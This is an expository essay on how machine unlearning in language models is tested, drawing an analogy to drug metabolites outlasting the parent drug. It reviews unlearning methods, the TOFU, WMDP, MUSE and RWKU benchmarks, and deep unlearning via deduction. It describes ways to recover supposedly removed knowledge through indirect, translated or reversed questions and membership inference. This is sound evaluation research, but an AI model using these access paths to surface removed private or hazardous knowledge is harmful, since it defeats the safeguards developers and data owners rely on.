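# Drug metabolites and residual knowledge after unlearning: what tests of the removed item can miss

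## What unlearning is and how its success is usually tested

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove chosen data or knowledge without retraining it from scratch. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, want to do this because the models memorise parts of their training text, some of which is private, copyrighted or dangerous. Developers usually check whether the removal worked by asking the model for the removed item.

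*The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this can mislead, in which a model has supposedly forgotten the novelist Stephen King. When asked who wrote *The Shining*, the model replies that it does not know. But it answers "Stephen King" when asked who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance, which is the same book. The exchange is an illustration, not a logged transcript, but in the paper's experiments roundabout questions did recover more of the supposedly forgotten information than plain ones on average.

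A direct query, such as "Who wrote *The Shining*?", asks for the target fact, the single fact the developer set out to remove, in the same or nearly the same form in which the developer removed it. The description through Jack Torrance, a translation of the question and a little further training are different access paths, or other ways to reach the same information.

Drug testing has a similar problem. The parent drug, which is the compound someone took, can disappear from the body within hours, while its metabolites, the compounds the body makes from it, remain detectable for days or weeks. A laboratory that tests only for the parent drug can correctly report a negative for someone who took it the day before.

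### Removing data and removing knowledge

Researchers divide a model's training data into a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which it should keep. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal of unlearning as making the original model behave like one trained on the retain set alone. Retraining would be the perfect solution in principle, but training a large model from scratch for every deletion request costs far too much. Practical methods are therefore approximate, and researchers compare their results with a retrained model in experiments small enough to make retraining affordable.

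This standard suits some purposes better than others. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a person can ask a company to delete their data, and a company that complies wants to remove the influence of those particular records. A developer worried about biological weapons instead wants to remove knowledge, whichever documents it came from.

Unlearning can achieve one of these purposes without achieving another. Suppose a developer deletes one encyclopedia article about *The Shining* from the training data and retrains the model. The article has no influence on the new model, but the model can still name the novel's author because many other pages mention it. Shah and colleagues' criterion for removal is that the model should behave as if it never saw the question and answer about *The Shining*, and so should fail to answer. This inference holds only if the forget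 set is the sole source of the fact.

### How the main methods work

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, which adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower its prediction error on a text. Gradient ascent adjusts them to raise the error on the forget set instead. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed doing this by negating the training objective. The method has no natural stopping point. Zhang and colleagues show that the steps stay about as large after the model has lost the text as before, and the model soon produces gibberish.

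Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts preference training, in which a model learns to favour a better answer over a worse one. NPO supplies only the worse answer, which is the forget-set text. In effect, it multiplies each gradient-ascent step by a weight, 2*r*^β/(1 + *r*^β), where *r* is the probability the model now gives the text divided by the probability it gave originally, and β is a setting the developer chooses. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero as the text becomes less probable, so the model collapses exponentially more slowly than under plain gradient ascent.

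To unlearn with a task vector, the developer trains a copy of the model on the forget set until the copy overfits. The task vector is the copy's weights minus the original's, and the developer subtracts it from the original weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced this method as forgetting by negation. The rationale is that if adding the vector improves a model's performance on the material, subtracting it should reduce that performance.

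Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on activations, the intermediate values a model computes while processing text. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes how training pushes the activations for forget-set text towards one fixed random vector. Training also keeps the activations for retain-set text near their original values.

Developers often add a similar anchor to gradient ascent and NPO, either ordinary training on the retain set or a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on that set. All four methods work from the particular texts in the forget set, so developers have to check whether the fact has also disappeared from everywhere else in the model, as they hope.

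### What the 2024 benchmarks measure

Later work builds on four benchmarks from 2024: TOFU, WMDP, MUSE and RWKU. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for language models. Shah and colleagues take their test subjects from TOFU and RWKU, and Qian, Zhang and colleagues base one of their datasets in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) on the Harry Potter novels that MUSE uses.

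*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem of multiple sources by using invented people. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors, then fine-tuned existing models, or trained them a little further, on all 4,000 pairs. Information about these authors appears nowhere else in the models' training data, so deleting the data is equivalent to deleting the knowledge. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors while retaining knowledge of the others, of real authors and of the wider world. A reference model takes little compute to make, because the researchers only have to fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the authors it should keep.

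To compare the unlearned model with the reference model, Maini and colleagues use a quantity they call the truth ratio. One of their invented authors, Carmen Montenegro, writes mainly historical fiction. For the question about her genre they prepare a paraphrase of the true answer and five false answers in the same format, for example that she writes romance. Then they compute

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average of } P(\text{false answer} \mid \text{question})^{1/\text{length}}}{P(\text{paraphrased true answer} \mid \text{question})^{1/\text{length}}}$$

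where *P* is the probability the model gives to an answer and the exponent corrects for the answer's length. A low ratio means that the model still favours the truth. The paraphrase matters because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence the model trained on. A model that no longer produces that sentence but still leans towards the fact will show it in the ratio.

Each question in the forget set yields one ratio for the unlearned model and one for the reference model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two collections. It finds the largest gap between their cumulative distribution curves and returns a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both collections came from the same distribution. TOFU calls this p-value forget quality. A high value means that the test did not detect a difference between the unlearned model and one never trained on the forget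 set.

Papers differ on how high the p-value must be for a method to pass. Maini and colleagues used the conventional threshold of 0.05, and none of the four methods they tried reached it, even when the model had to forget only two authors. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, state TOFU's criterion as p above 0.1. The choice of threshold can determine whether a method passes. In Lizzo and Heck's English-language results, a method called FLAT scores 0.084, 0.069 and 0.077 on three families of models, which passes at 0.05 but fails at 0.1. Their own method, UNLEARN, scores between 0.215 and 0.315 and passes at both.

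The test's sensitivity also depends on the size of the forget set. Two authors give 40 questions, and with 40 ratios on each side, the curves have to differ by roughly 0.27 at some point for the test to separate them at the 0.1 level. Twenty authors give 400 questions, so a gap of under 0.09 is enough. Passing the small task therefore rules out much less than passing the large one. Both results also cover only the questions in TOFU. Maini and colleagues warned from the start that a method might alter a model's output only around a particular query, "creating a false promise of unlearning".

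*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model has unlearned dangerous knowledge. The benchmark, whose name stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has about four thousand expert-written multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous information, because publishing the hazardous information itself would help people who want to cause harm. An unlearning method succeeds if the model's accuracy falls to about 25 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among four options, while its general ability holds up. The test does not use a retrained model for comparison.

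Li and colleagues tried this with CUT, an early form of RMU that steered activations towards those of a self-described novice instead of a random vector. On Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the biosecurity questions fell from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 per cent. However, accuracy fell sharply on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, the legitimate subjects closest to the targeted knowledge.

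*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sets six requirements for unlearning. Data owners want a model that does not reproduce their text word for word, cannot answer questions about it, and does not reveal that their text was in its training data. The company running the model wants it to stay useful and to handle large forget sets and successive deletion requests. The tests use BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, each with a reference model fine-tuned only on the retain set.

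MUSE shows why a reference model is useful. On questions about the forgotten news articles, the original model scored 63.9 on a scale that measures overlap with the right answer. The reference model, which had never seen the articles, still scored 33.1, presumably because some answers are guessable and some words overlap by chance. The model unlearned with plain gradient ascent scored 0.0, but it also scored 0.0 on the material it should have kept, because it had stopped giving sensible answers to anything. Without the reference model, its score on the forgotten articles would look like the best possible result.

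Lee and colleagues test for leakage with a membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's prediction error whether a given text was in the training data. Unusually low error suggests that it was, but some unlearning methods raise the error on forgotten articles so much that an attacker can distinguish them from articles the model was never trained on. NPO combined with training on the retain set cut word-for-word reproduction of the news articles from 58.4 to 1.2. On the leakage measure, where the reference model scores 0 and the original model −99.8, it scored 105.8. Someone who checked only for copied passages would have passed this model, even though it also still scored 54.6 on questions about the articles, well above the reference model's 33.1.

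*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) also uses Stephen King as an example. Its 200 targets are famous people about whom existing models can already answer questions. The developer receives the model and a name but no forget set, because a model may have been trained on more documents about a famous person than anyone could list. After unlearning King, a model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

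RWKU has the widest range of questions of the four benchmarks. Its 13,131 probes include fill-in-the-blank sentences, ordinary questions, and nine kinds of adversarial prompt, among them aliases, reversed questions whose answer is the person, and questions in French, German and Spanish. The format of a question alone can change the result. Jin and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to say it did not know the answer to any question about a target person. Its score fell from 76.4 to 13.4 on ordinary questions, but only from 85.9 to 72.7 on fill-in-the-blank sentences about the same people.

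### The argument from drug testing

The benchmarks thus disagree about what to ask and about what to compare the answers with, and Kang, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Imperative*, find no widely accepted standard for measuring or verifying unlearning in language models. What a claim of removal amounts to depends on the test behind it. The comparison with drug testing turns that observation into an argument:

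1. A negative test result is evidence only about the thing the test looks for.
2. Unlearning can leave derived traces in a model. A derived trace is anything, other than the direct answer, from which someone can recover the target fact or infer that it was once there.
3. Direct queries miss some of these traces.
4. The traces matter to what a claim of removal promises.

Therefore a claim of removal should state its tested range: the access paths, the effort and the sensitivity at which someone has tested it.

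A negative result covers only what the test looks for. This is close to a truism, and pharmacology has clear examples of it. The claims about traces left after unlearning, however, are empirical and could have turned out false. If removing the direct answer always removed every other trace too, a direct query would be a sufficient test.

Lizzo and Heck reach a similar conclusion without drawing on pharmacology. They distinguish behavioural forgetting, where a model appears to have forgotten under one fixed set of questions, from inaccessibility, where nobody can recover the information by any method in a specified set. They want benchmark results to include the access paths against which a claim of forgetting has held up. They also argue that a fixed set of questions supports only a claim about that benchmark, in reply to the objection that broad testing is expensive and a fixed set is a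 reasonable standard in practice. This seems right, and a developer on a small budget can still run a narrow test if the claim is equally narrow.

Whether the traces matter depends on what the developer promised and to whom. A publisher who wants a model to stop reproducing a novel has little reason to mind that it can still name the novelist. Lee and colleagues describe a developer who uses unlearning to remove a patient's records from a medical diagnosis model. Even if no question makes the model reproduce any of those records, an attacker who can tell that it was trained on them can link the patient to the disease.

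## Why a drug test can find metabolites after the drug has gone

The argument's first premise is that a negative result covers only what the test looks for, and pharmacologists can quantify this. The amount of most drugs in the body falls predictably, so they can use the rate of decline to work out how long a given test will stay positive. They can do the same for each metabolite, though the figures usually differ.

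### Half-life, cut-off and detection window

The body removes most drugs by first-order elimination, which means that in any short interval it removes a fixed fraction of whatever is left. If *C* is the concentration of the drug and *k* is its elimination rate constant, then

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = -kC, \qquad C(t) = C_0\,e^{-kt}$$

where *C*₀ is the starting concentration and *t* is the time since then. The half-life *h*, the time in which the concentration falls by half, is ln 2/*k*, or about 0.69/*k*. It is the same at every level: the drug takes as long to fall from 1,000 units to 500 as from 2 units to 1.

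On this equation the concentration never quite reaches zero, so it is the test that fixes when the detection window closes. A laboratory reports a sample as positive only above some cut-off, *c*. After *n* half-lives the concentration is *C*₀/2ⁿ, and the window closes when that equals *c*. Solving for *n* and multiplying by the half-life gives the length of the window:

$$T = h \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{C_0}{c}\right)$$

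Suppose a drug's concentration starts at 1,000 times the test's cut-off. It has to halve about ten times to reach the cut-off, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. With a half-life of one hour, the drug is detectable for about 10 hours. A metabolite that starts at the same multiple of its own cut-off but has a half-life of 12 hours is detectable for about 120 hours, or five days.

The half-life affects the detection window far more than the dose or the sensitivity of the test. Doubling the half-life doubles the window, while doubling the dose adds only one half-life to it. Making the test ten times more sensitive adds 3.3 half-lives, which is about three hours for the drug in the example and 40 for the metabolite. No test, however sensitive, could find the one-hour drug after five days, because it would have halved 120 times. Fifty milligrams of cocaine contain roughly 10²⁰ molecules, which about 66 halvings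 would reduce to a single molecule, so none of the parent drug would be left by then.

Cocaine's half-life is close to that of the fast drug in the example. According to *Clinical Potential of an Enzyme-based Novel Therapy for Cocaine Overdose*, it averages about 93 minutes in the blood after a dose of 50 milligrams. If the concentration started at 1,000 times the cut-off, the detection window would be about 15 hours. At high doses, the enzymes that break cocaine down become saturated and can no longer remove a fixed fraction of it per hour, so the half-life is longer and the formula underestimates the window.

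In an experiment with LGD-4033, a muscle-building drug banned in sport, the detection window depended only weakly on the dose. Five volunteers took single doses of 1, 10 and 50 micrograms, and *Quantification of the Carboxylated LGD‐4033 Long‐Term Metabolite* reports that one metabolite stayed detectable in their urine for up to 96, 192 and 312 hours respectively. Fifty times the dose made the longest window only a little over three times as long. The results fit the formula only loosely, because the step from 1 to 10 micrograms implies a half-life of about 29 hours and the step from 10 to 50 implies about 52, when the two should be equal.

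### When a metabolite outlasts its parent drug

So far the example has simply assumed a slow metabolite that is present from the start. In reality the metabolite appears as the drug disappears. Let *P* be the amount of parent drug in the body and *M* the amount of the metabolite. The parent leaves at a rate *k*₁*P*, a fraction *f* of what leaves becomes the metabolite, and the body removes the metabolite at a rate *k*₂*M*:

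$$\frac{dP}{dt} = -k_1 P, \qquad \frac{dM}{dt} = f k_1 P - k_2 M$$

If there is no metabolite at the start, the solution is

$$M(t) = fD\,\frac{k_1}{k_1-k_2}\left(e^{-k_2 t} - e^{-k_1 t}\right)$$

Here *M*(*t*) is the amount of metabolite in the body at time *t* after the dose, *D* is the dose, *f* is the fraction of the dose that the body turns into this metabolite, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the elimination rate constants of the parent drug and the metabolite, respectively. Amounts are in moles, and one molecule of drug makes one molecule of metabolite. The equation assumes that the whole dose enters the body at once and that *k*₁ and *k*₂ differ.

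The bracket contains two exponentials, and after a while only the slower one matters. If *k*₂ is smaller than *k*₁, the term with *k*₁ dies away first and leaves

$$M(t) \approx fD\,\frac{k_1}{k_1-k_2}\,e^{-k_2 t}$$

If the metabolite's elimination rate constant, *k*₂, is smaller than the drug's, *k*₁, the metabolite eventually falls with its own half-life, which is longer than the drug's. If *k*₂ is larger, the metabolite eventually falls with the drug's half-life. The body could clear it faster, but the remaining drug keeps producing more.

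The two cases look like this for half-lives of 1 and 12 hours, if all of the drug becomes the metabolite and the test can detect a thousandth of the dose:

| | Drug 1 h, metabolite 12 h | Drug 12 h, metabolite 1 h |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolite at its peak, 3.9 h after the dose | 80% of the dose | 7% of the dose |
| Half-life with which the metabolite finally falls | 12 h | 12 h |
| Window for the drug | about 10 h | about 120 h |
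| Window for the metabolite | about 121 h | about 78 h |

For the fast drug and the slow metabolite, a test for the metabolite can detect use twelve times as far back as a test for the drug. If the half-lives were swapped, the laboratory would do better to test for the drug. A metabolite therefore declines at its own slower rate only when its rate constant, *k*₂, is smaller than the drug's, *k*₁.

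The table also shows that the metabolite peaks at the same time and has the same final half-life in both cases. Exchanging *k*₁ and *k*₂ changes the height of the curve but not its shape, so nobody can tell from the shape whether the body is slow to remove the metabolite or slow to make it.

In the second case, which pharmacologists call formation rate-limited, the curves for drug and metabolite become parallel straight lines on a logarithmic scale, as *Exact solution for the kinetics of reversible reaction* describes. The metabolite's line can still lie above the drug's if the metabolite spreads through a smaller volume of the body and is therefore more concentrated. A test might then find the metabolite for longer, even though its concentration falls no more slowly than the drug's.

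Toxicologists found this pattern in mice exposed to dioxin-like pollutants. In the liver, levels of two of the metabolites fell with half-lives similar to those of their parent compounds, and the ratio of metabolite to parent did not change significantly over time. *Uptake, Elimination and Metabolism of Brominated Dibenzofurans in Mice* therefore warns that the measured half-lives are not the metabolites' own.

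For most drugs of abuse, the metabolites last longer than the drug itself. StatPearls' *Clinical Drug Testing* (2023), a reference article for clinicians, lists the usual targets as benzoylecgonine for cocaine, morphine for heroin, and a carboxylated form of THC for cannabis. Amphetamines are its exception, because laboratories find the parent drug in urine. Commercial screening tests use antibodies that bind to a chosen target compound. In *Using molecular similarity to highlight the challenges*, Krasowski, Pizon and colleagues (2009) compared amphetamine tests on the US market, all of which target amphetamine, methamphetamine or both. Whether traces outlast their source depends on the drug, so the comparison with unlearning can't assume that they always do.

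A metabolite can outlast its drug and still disappear quickly. The body converts heroin within minutes into 6-monoacetylmorphine, which only heroin produces, and then converts that into morphine. *Differentiation of Therapeutic and Illicit Drug Use via Metabolite Profiling* (Stoeva-Grigorova, Hvarchanova and colleagues, 2025) gives a detection window for 6-monoacetylmorphine of about 6 to 8 hours, or at most 24 hours under the best laboratory conditions. According to StatPearls, heroin's metabolites as a group can remain detectable for 11 days after heavy use, but morphine also comes from other sources, such as codeine, so morphine found after 6-monoacetylmorphine has disappeared may not have come from heroin.

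### Lowering the cut-off for cocaine

Cocaine is gone from the blood within a day or so, and laboratories mostly detect its use by testing urine for its metabolite benzoylecgonine. They typically screen at 150 nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL) and confirm positives with a more exact method at 100 ng/mL. Nickley, Pesce and Krock (2017), in *A sensitive assay for urinary cocaine metabolite benzoylecgonine shows more positive results*, asked how many users those limits miss. They developed a mass-spectrometry test that could measure down to 5 ng/mL and applied it to samples from pain-management and rehabilitation patients. To rule out residue from stronger samples in the same batch, they repeated every measurement below 100 ng/mL in a run without strong samples.

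Of the 4,252 samples above 5 ng/mL, only 2,046 were above 100 ng/mL, the usual confirmation limit. The other 2,206 (51.9 per cent) would have tested negative at that limit. The two counts differ only because of the cut-off the laboratory chose.

Nickley and colleagues call 51.9 per cent a false negative rate, which gives their test a little too much credit. The figure is a share of the samples that were positive at 5 ng/mL, so it leaves out anyone whose level had already fallen below that. It also depends on who was tested, since a group with more people who last used cocaine a week or two ago will have more low readings. A report of "below 100 ng/mL" was true of all 2,206 samples counted as false negatives, and would be false only if someone read it as "has not used cocaine". All three researchers worked for Precision Diagnostics, the testing laboratory that developed the assay, and a company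 that sells drug tests has an interest in showing that the usual ones miss people. That interest hardly matters for the two counts, which are simple, but it matters more for the conclusion that the usual cut-off is too high, because very low levels can also come from contamination.

Their second result concerns time. They followed three patients over several weeks and put the detection window at between 17 and 22 days. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had given up to 10 days after a binge. The measurements for one of the patients, corrected for how dilute the urine was, show where the extra time comes from:

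| Day | Benzoylecgonine | Half-life since the previous sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,707 | – |
| 3 | 132 | 11 hours |
| 5 | 46 | 30 hours |
| 10 | 9 | 50 hours |
| 17 | 4 | 140 hours |

The half-life is supposed to be constant, but here it grows almost thirteenfold. A fall from 12,707 to 4 takes between 11 and 12 halvings. If each halving had taken the initial 11 hours, the patient would have reached 4 after a little more than five days instead of 17.

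The formula for the detection window fails here because it treats the body as a single well-mixed container. Nickley and colleagues conclude that such a model does not fit, and describe a rapid first phase followed by a slow one. The usual explanation for a curve of this kind is that some of the compound moves into other tissues and returns from them slowly. A common way to describe it is to add two exponentials,

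$$C(t) = A\,e^{-\alpha t} + B\,e^{-\beta t}$$

in which *α* is the fast rate constant, *β* is the slow one, and *A* and *B* are the amounts that start in each phase. Even this is a simplification for the patient in the table, whose half-life kept lengthening at each step.

With a curve like this, the half-life that applies depends on the cut-off. Halving the cut-off extends detection by one half-life, which was 11 hours near the top of this patient's curve and almost six days near the bottom. The simple formula therefore understates how much detection time a more sensitive test adds, and a half-life measured in the first days after use can't safely be applied to the last traces.

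The evidence for the window of 17 to 22 days is much weaker than the evidence for the counts. The window comes from a handful of patients whose levels never rose, which the researchers took to mean that they had not used cocaine again. But the samples were a week apart, so a small dose between them could have slowed the fall without reversing it, making the half-life look longer. However, Nickley and colleagues found similar numbers in a 1988 study of heavy users by Weiss and Gawin, in which benzoylecgonine was detectable up to 21 days after use. StatPearls also gives three weeks for cocaine metabolites after heavy, chronic use, and only one to three days for most drugs after a small dose.

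Other metabolites can last longer than benzoylecgonine. The review *Cocaine* describes a study in which six people smoked measured doses of cocaine and researchers tracked several metabolites in their urine. Ecgonine methyl ester stayed detectable longest, for up to 164 hours after a 40-milligram dose.

### Choosing a better target for a steroid

Anti-doping laboratories have more reason than most to look for the longest-lasting compound, because an athlete may stop taking a steroid weeks before a competition and still benefit during it. The best markers are generally the ones the body excretes longest, according to *Further Insights Into the Metabolism of LGD‐4033 in Human Urine*, even if it excretes others in larger amounts.

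Dehydrochloromethyltestosterone (DHCMT), an anabolic steroid also known as oral turinabol, shows how much can depend on which metabolite a laboratory tests for. In 2011 chemists at the Moscow Antidoping Centre identified several new DHCMT metabolites that remain in urine for a long time. They then tested routine samples from athletes for both the new metabolites and the known ones. The most useful new metabolite was named M3. Sobolevsky and Rodchenkov report in *Long-term detection of dehydrochloromethyltestosterone* that the laboratory had 25 positive findings for DHCMT in 2011. Only 4 of those would have been positive on the older long-term metabolite, and only 1 on another known metabolite, 6β-hydroxy-DHCMT. By September 2012 the laboratory had reported 28 more, most of them based on M3 alone.

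M3 is hard to detect with confidence without tandem mass spectrometry, which selects a fragment of the molecule by its mass, breaks it up, and measures the pieces. But a laboratory using this method to look for the older metabolite would still have missed most of these athletes. Sobolevsky and Rodchenkov did not advise laboratories to drop the older target, because in rare cases it is more abundant than M3.

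To see how M3 behaves over time, the researchers gave one volunteer, a 34-year-old man, a capsule of an over-the-counter supplement containing a steroid closely related to DHCMT that the body turns into the same metabolites. M3 reached its maximum after 48 hours, showed no decrease up to the fifth day, and was still detectable on day 30, when the collection ended. The researchers took the plateau as a sign that M3 forms slowly. If so, M3 may persist partly because the body supplies it slowly, as in the second column of the table of half-lives above, and its own half-life could be shorter than the curve suggests. The cause doesn't matter to a laboratory that only wants to look back a month. However, the experiment is weak evidence for a detection window because it tested only one man, with one capsule of a related compound.

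The Moscow figures may also be unreliable because a later inquiry for the World Anti-Doping Agency found a systematic, centralised cover-up of doping in Russia at around this time. The laboratory may have seen more positives than the 25 reported, and if officials chose which ones to report, the ratio of 25 to 4 to 1 could be wrong. Re-tests by laboratories elsewhere are better evidence that the older methods had missed a great deal of DHCMT.

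### How re-tests overturned old negatives

The International Olympic Committee has stored all the anti-doping samples from its summer Games since Athens in 2004. At first it could re-test them for eight years, and a later rule change extended this to ten. The first re-analysis came six months after the 2008 Games in Beijing, when a test became available for CERA, a drug that raises the number of red blood cells. It caught six athletes, two of them medallists. The larger programmes that followed relied on tests for the new long-term metabolites of steroids.

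Kolliari-Turner, Lima and colleagues, in *Analysis of Anti-Doping Rule Violations that have impacted medal results*, collected every known case in which doping affected a medal at the summer Games from 1968 to 2012, and counted 134 medals. Officials identified the violation during the Games in only 35 cases (26 per cent). Re-tests of stored samples accounted for 76 (57 per cent), and the rest came from violations before the Games that emerged later. The violations found by re-tests were announced on average 6.8 years after the Games ended.

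The re-tests caught 142 athletes, including those without medals, and 90 per cent of their samples contained metabolites of synthetic steroids. DHCMT accounted for 100 of the 191 detections, and stanozolol, another steroid, for 50.

In these cases, both laboratories tested the same urine. The metabolite was already present when the first laboratory reported a negative, and the later laboratory found it by using a better target or a more sensitive instrument. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues think that the athletes had timed their drug use to avoid detection by the tests then available. An athlete who knows a test's detection window can stop just early enough to pass, and is caught only if someone later finds a metabolite with a longer window.

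The 57 per cent is a share of the medals in which doping has come to light, so it does not measure how many medallists doped. The rate of positives among re-tested samples does not represent all athletes either, because officials picked samples by risk, preferring those from successful athletes in sports where doping is common. For the 2012 Games in London, *Institutional initiatives of the International Olympic Committee’s anti-doping policies* lists 7 positives among about 5,000 original tests and 73 among 2,727 re-tests. Part of this large gap is due to how officials selected the samples.

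The International Testing Agency (2023), which now runs the re-testing for the Olympic Committee, attributes most of the 73 London cases to a detection method for steroids that laboratories introduced after those Games. The laboratory at the next summer Games, in Rio de Janeiro in 2016, already had that method. If the method explains most of the London cases, re-tests of the Rio samples should find far fewer, and so far they have. The International Testing Agency (2026) had counted ten by January, near the end of the programme. The comparison is limited because the agency has not yet published how many Rio samples it re-tested, and athletes may have switched drugs once they knew about the method.

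Even those ten had passed a test that was up to date in 2016. The agency attributes most of them to even newer methods and to steroid metabolites that nobody could detect at the time. One of the athletes was a Belarusian wrestler who gave a urine sample in August 2016. The re-test found a metabolite of DHCMT, and a sports tribunal disqualified his results in September 2026, according to the International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges CAS ADD decision disqualifying results of wrestler Soslan Daurov*.

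Chemists are still finding metabolites that stay detectable for longer. Thevis, Kuuranne and Geyer (2026), in *Annual Banned‐Substance Review 18th Edition*, describe a study in which men took 10 milligrams of metandienone, another steroid, and gave urine samples for up to 60 days. The study found evidence of a metabolite that can be detected for a considerably long time. A sample that tested negative for metandienone a few years ago may therefore also test positive if it is re-tested.

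### What a negative result depends on

How long a drug is detectable also depends on the type of sample. Detection times are generally longest in hair, followed by urine, sweat, saliva and blood, according to Verstraete's review *Detection times of drugs of abuse in blood, urine, and oral fluid* (2004). Most drugs of abuse stay above a few nanograms per millilitre of blood for one or two days. In urine, they are detectable for one and a half to four days after a single dose, and for about a week in regular users. Someone who took a drug three days ago can therefore correctly test negative in blood and positive in urine on the same day.

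A negative drug test thus depends on four things: the target compound, the type of sample, the cut-off, and the time between use and sampling. The laboratory chooses the first three and can print them on its report. The name of the test is a poor substitute for these details. Krasowski and colleagues compared six commercial screening tests for amphetamines and looked up how much MDMA (ecstasy) each needed to produce the same reaction as 1,000 ng/mL of amphetamine. The amounts ranged from 1,300 to 697,000 ng/mL. A patient who had taken ecstasy could therefore test positive at one hospital and negative at another, on two tests with the same name.

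The laboratory usually doesn't know the time since use, unlike the other three factors, and a person who denies taking the drug will not supply a date. But the laboratory can use those three factors to work out the period in which it would probably have detected use. For benzoylecgonine in urine at 100 ng/mL, that period covers the last few days. The patient's level in the table above had fallen to 132 ng/mL by the third day, from nearly a hundred times that.

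## Removed facts that can be deduced from facts left behind

A laboratory that tests only for the parent drug can miss drug use when only a metabolite remains. Similarly, a language model may retain facts that imply the one removed. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from an invented family. A developer makes a model unlearn that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model stops giving that answer, but it still names Xavier Ross as Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. Anyone who gets those two answers from the model can work out the removed fact.

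Here the person asking does the reasoning. A model may also chain the facts itself when a single question requires it, but the person can deduce the removed fact even if the model can't.

### When a fact is deeply unlearned

Wu and colleagues write each fact as two names and a relation, so (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross) means that Camila's child is Wyatt. Rules connect facts that together imply another. The rule in the example is

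$$(X, \text{husband}, Z) \wedge (Y, \text{father}, Z) \rightarrow (X, \text{child}, Y)$$

The rule is that if Z is X's husband and Y's father, then Y is X's child. A deduction is only as reliable as its rule, and this rule can fail in a real family, where Y could be X's stepchild.

Let *K* be the set of facts the model holds before unlearning and *R* the set of rules. The deductive closure of *K*, written Ω(*K*, *R*), is the smallest set that contains *K* and to which the rules can add nothing new. To build it, one applies every rule to the facts in *K*, adds the results, and repeats until no new facts appear. An unlearning method that removes a set of facts *U* deeply unlearns the target fact *k* if

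$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\; R)$$

where *K* \ *U* is the set of facts that remain. If the method removes *k* but the remaining facts still imply it, Wu and colleagues call the unlearning superficial.

There is usually more than one way to block a deduction. In the example, the developer could remove either Camila's marriage or Wyatt's father along with the target. Each of these pairs is a minimal set, meaning that removing only part of it would leave the target in place or deducible. If the model also holds that Wyatt has a sister and that the sister's mother is Camila, the developer has to remove one of those two facts as well, which makes four minimal sets of three facts each. Wu and colleagues' search found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the facts in their data, and unlearning one fact could require removing more than ten.

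Their search removes one fact at random from each way of deducing the target. It then does the same for each fact it has removed, since the remaining facts might imply that one too. Finally, it puts back any fact whose removal was unnecessary. Repeating this with different random choices produces different minimal sets.

Two measures compare what a method removed, *U*, with the minimal set *U*\* that it came closest to removing in full:

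$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{|(K \setminus U^*) \setminus U|}{|K \setminus U^*|}$$

Recall is the share of the minimal set that the method removed. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that it left intact. If the model holds only the three facts about Camila, Xavier and Wyatt, a method that removes just the target has a recall of 1/2 and an accuracy of 1.

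Recall gives partial credit, so a failed removal can look like a near success. Any removal that makes the target impossible to deduce must include a whole minimal set, which gives a recall of exactly 1. A recall of 0.8 therefore means that someone can still deduce the target, unless the search overlooked the relevant minimal set.

### The cost of deeply unlearning one fact

Wu and colleagues tested this on invented people because real databases are incomplete. One, for example, listed a country as another's neighbour but not the reverse. Their dataset, EDU-RELAT, covers 100 people over four generations. It has 400 facts about family relationships, 300 about birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others.

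The researchers fine-tuned four models on all 700 facts and then unlearned 55 family facts, one at a time. They used gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and a method called Who's Harry Potter (WHP). WHP lowers the probability of words that a copy of the model, overfitted to the target, favours more strongly than the original does. Each method has a setting that makes it more or less aggressive. The researchers varied it, then recorded the recall a method reached while keeping accuracy at 0.8 or more, and the accuracy it kept while reaching a recall of 0.8 or more. These are the averages for the two larger models:

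| Method | Recall, Llama 2 7B | Recall, Llama 3 8B | Accuracy, Llama 2 7B | Accuracy, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| NPO | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Task vector | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

No method averaged 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. WHP did much worse than the others because its recall stayed low no matter how aggressive the setting. Gradient ascent could remove just the target fact with little loss of accuracy, so a developer who tested only with direct queries would have seen a clean removal.

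Even at the best accuracy in the table, 0.77, removing most of what implied a single fact made the model lose roughly 160 of its 700 facts. The losses were concentrated among facts close to the target. With gradient ascent on the two Llama models, accuracy stayed above 0.8 for biographical facts but was only about 0.6 for family relationships.

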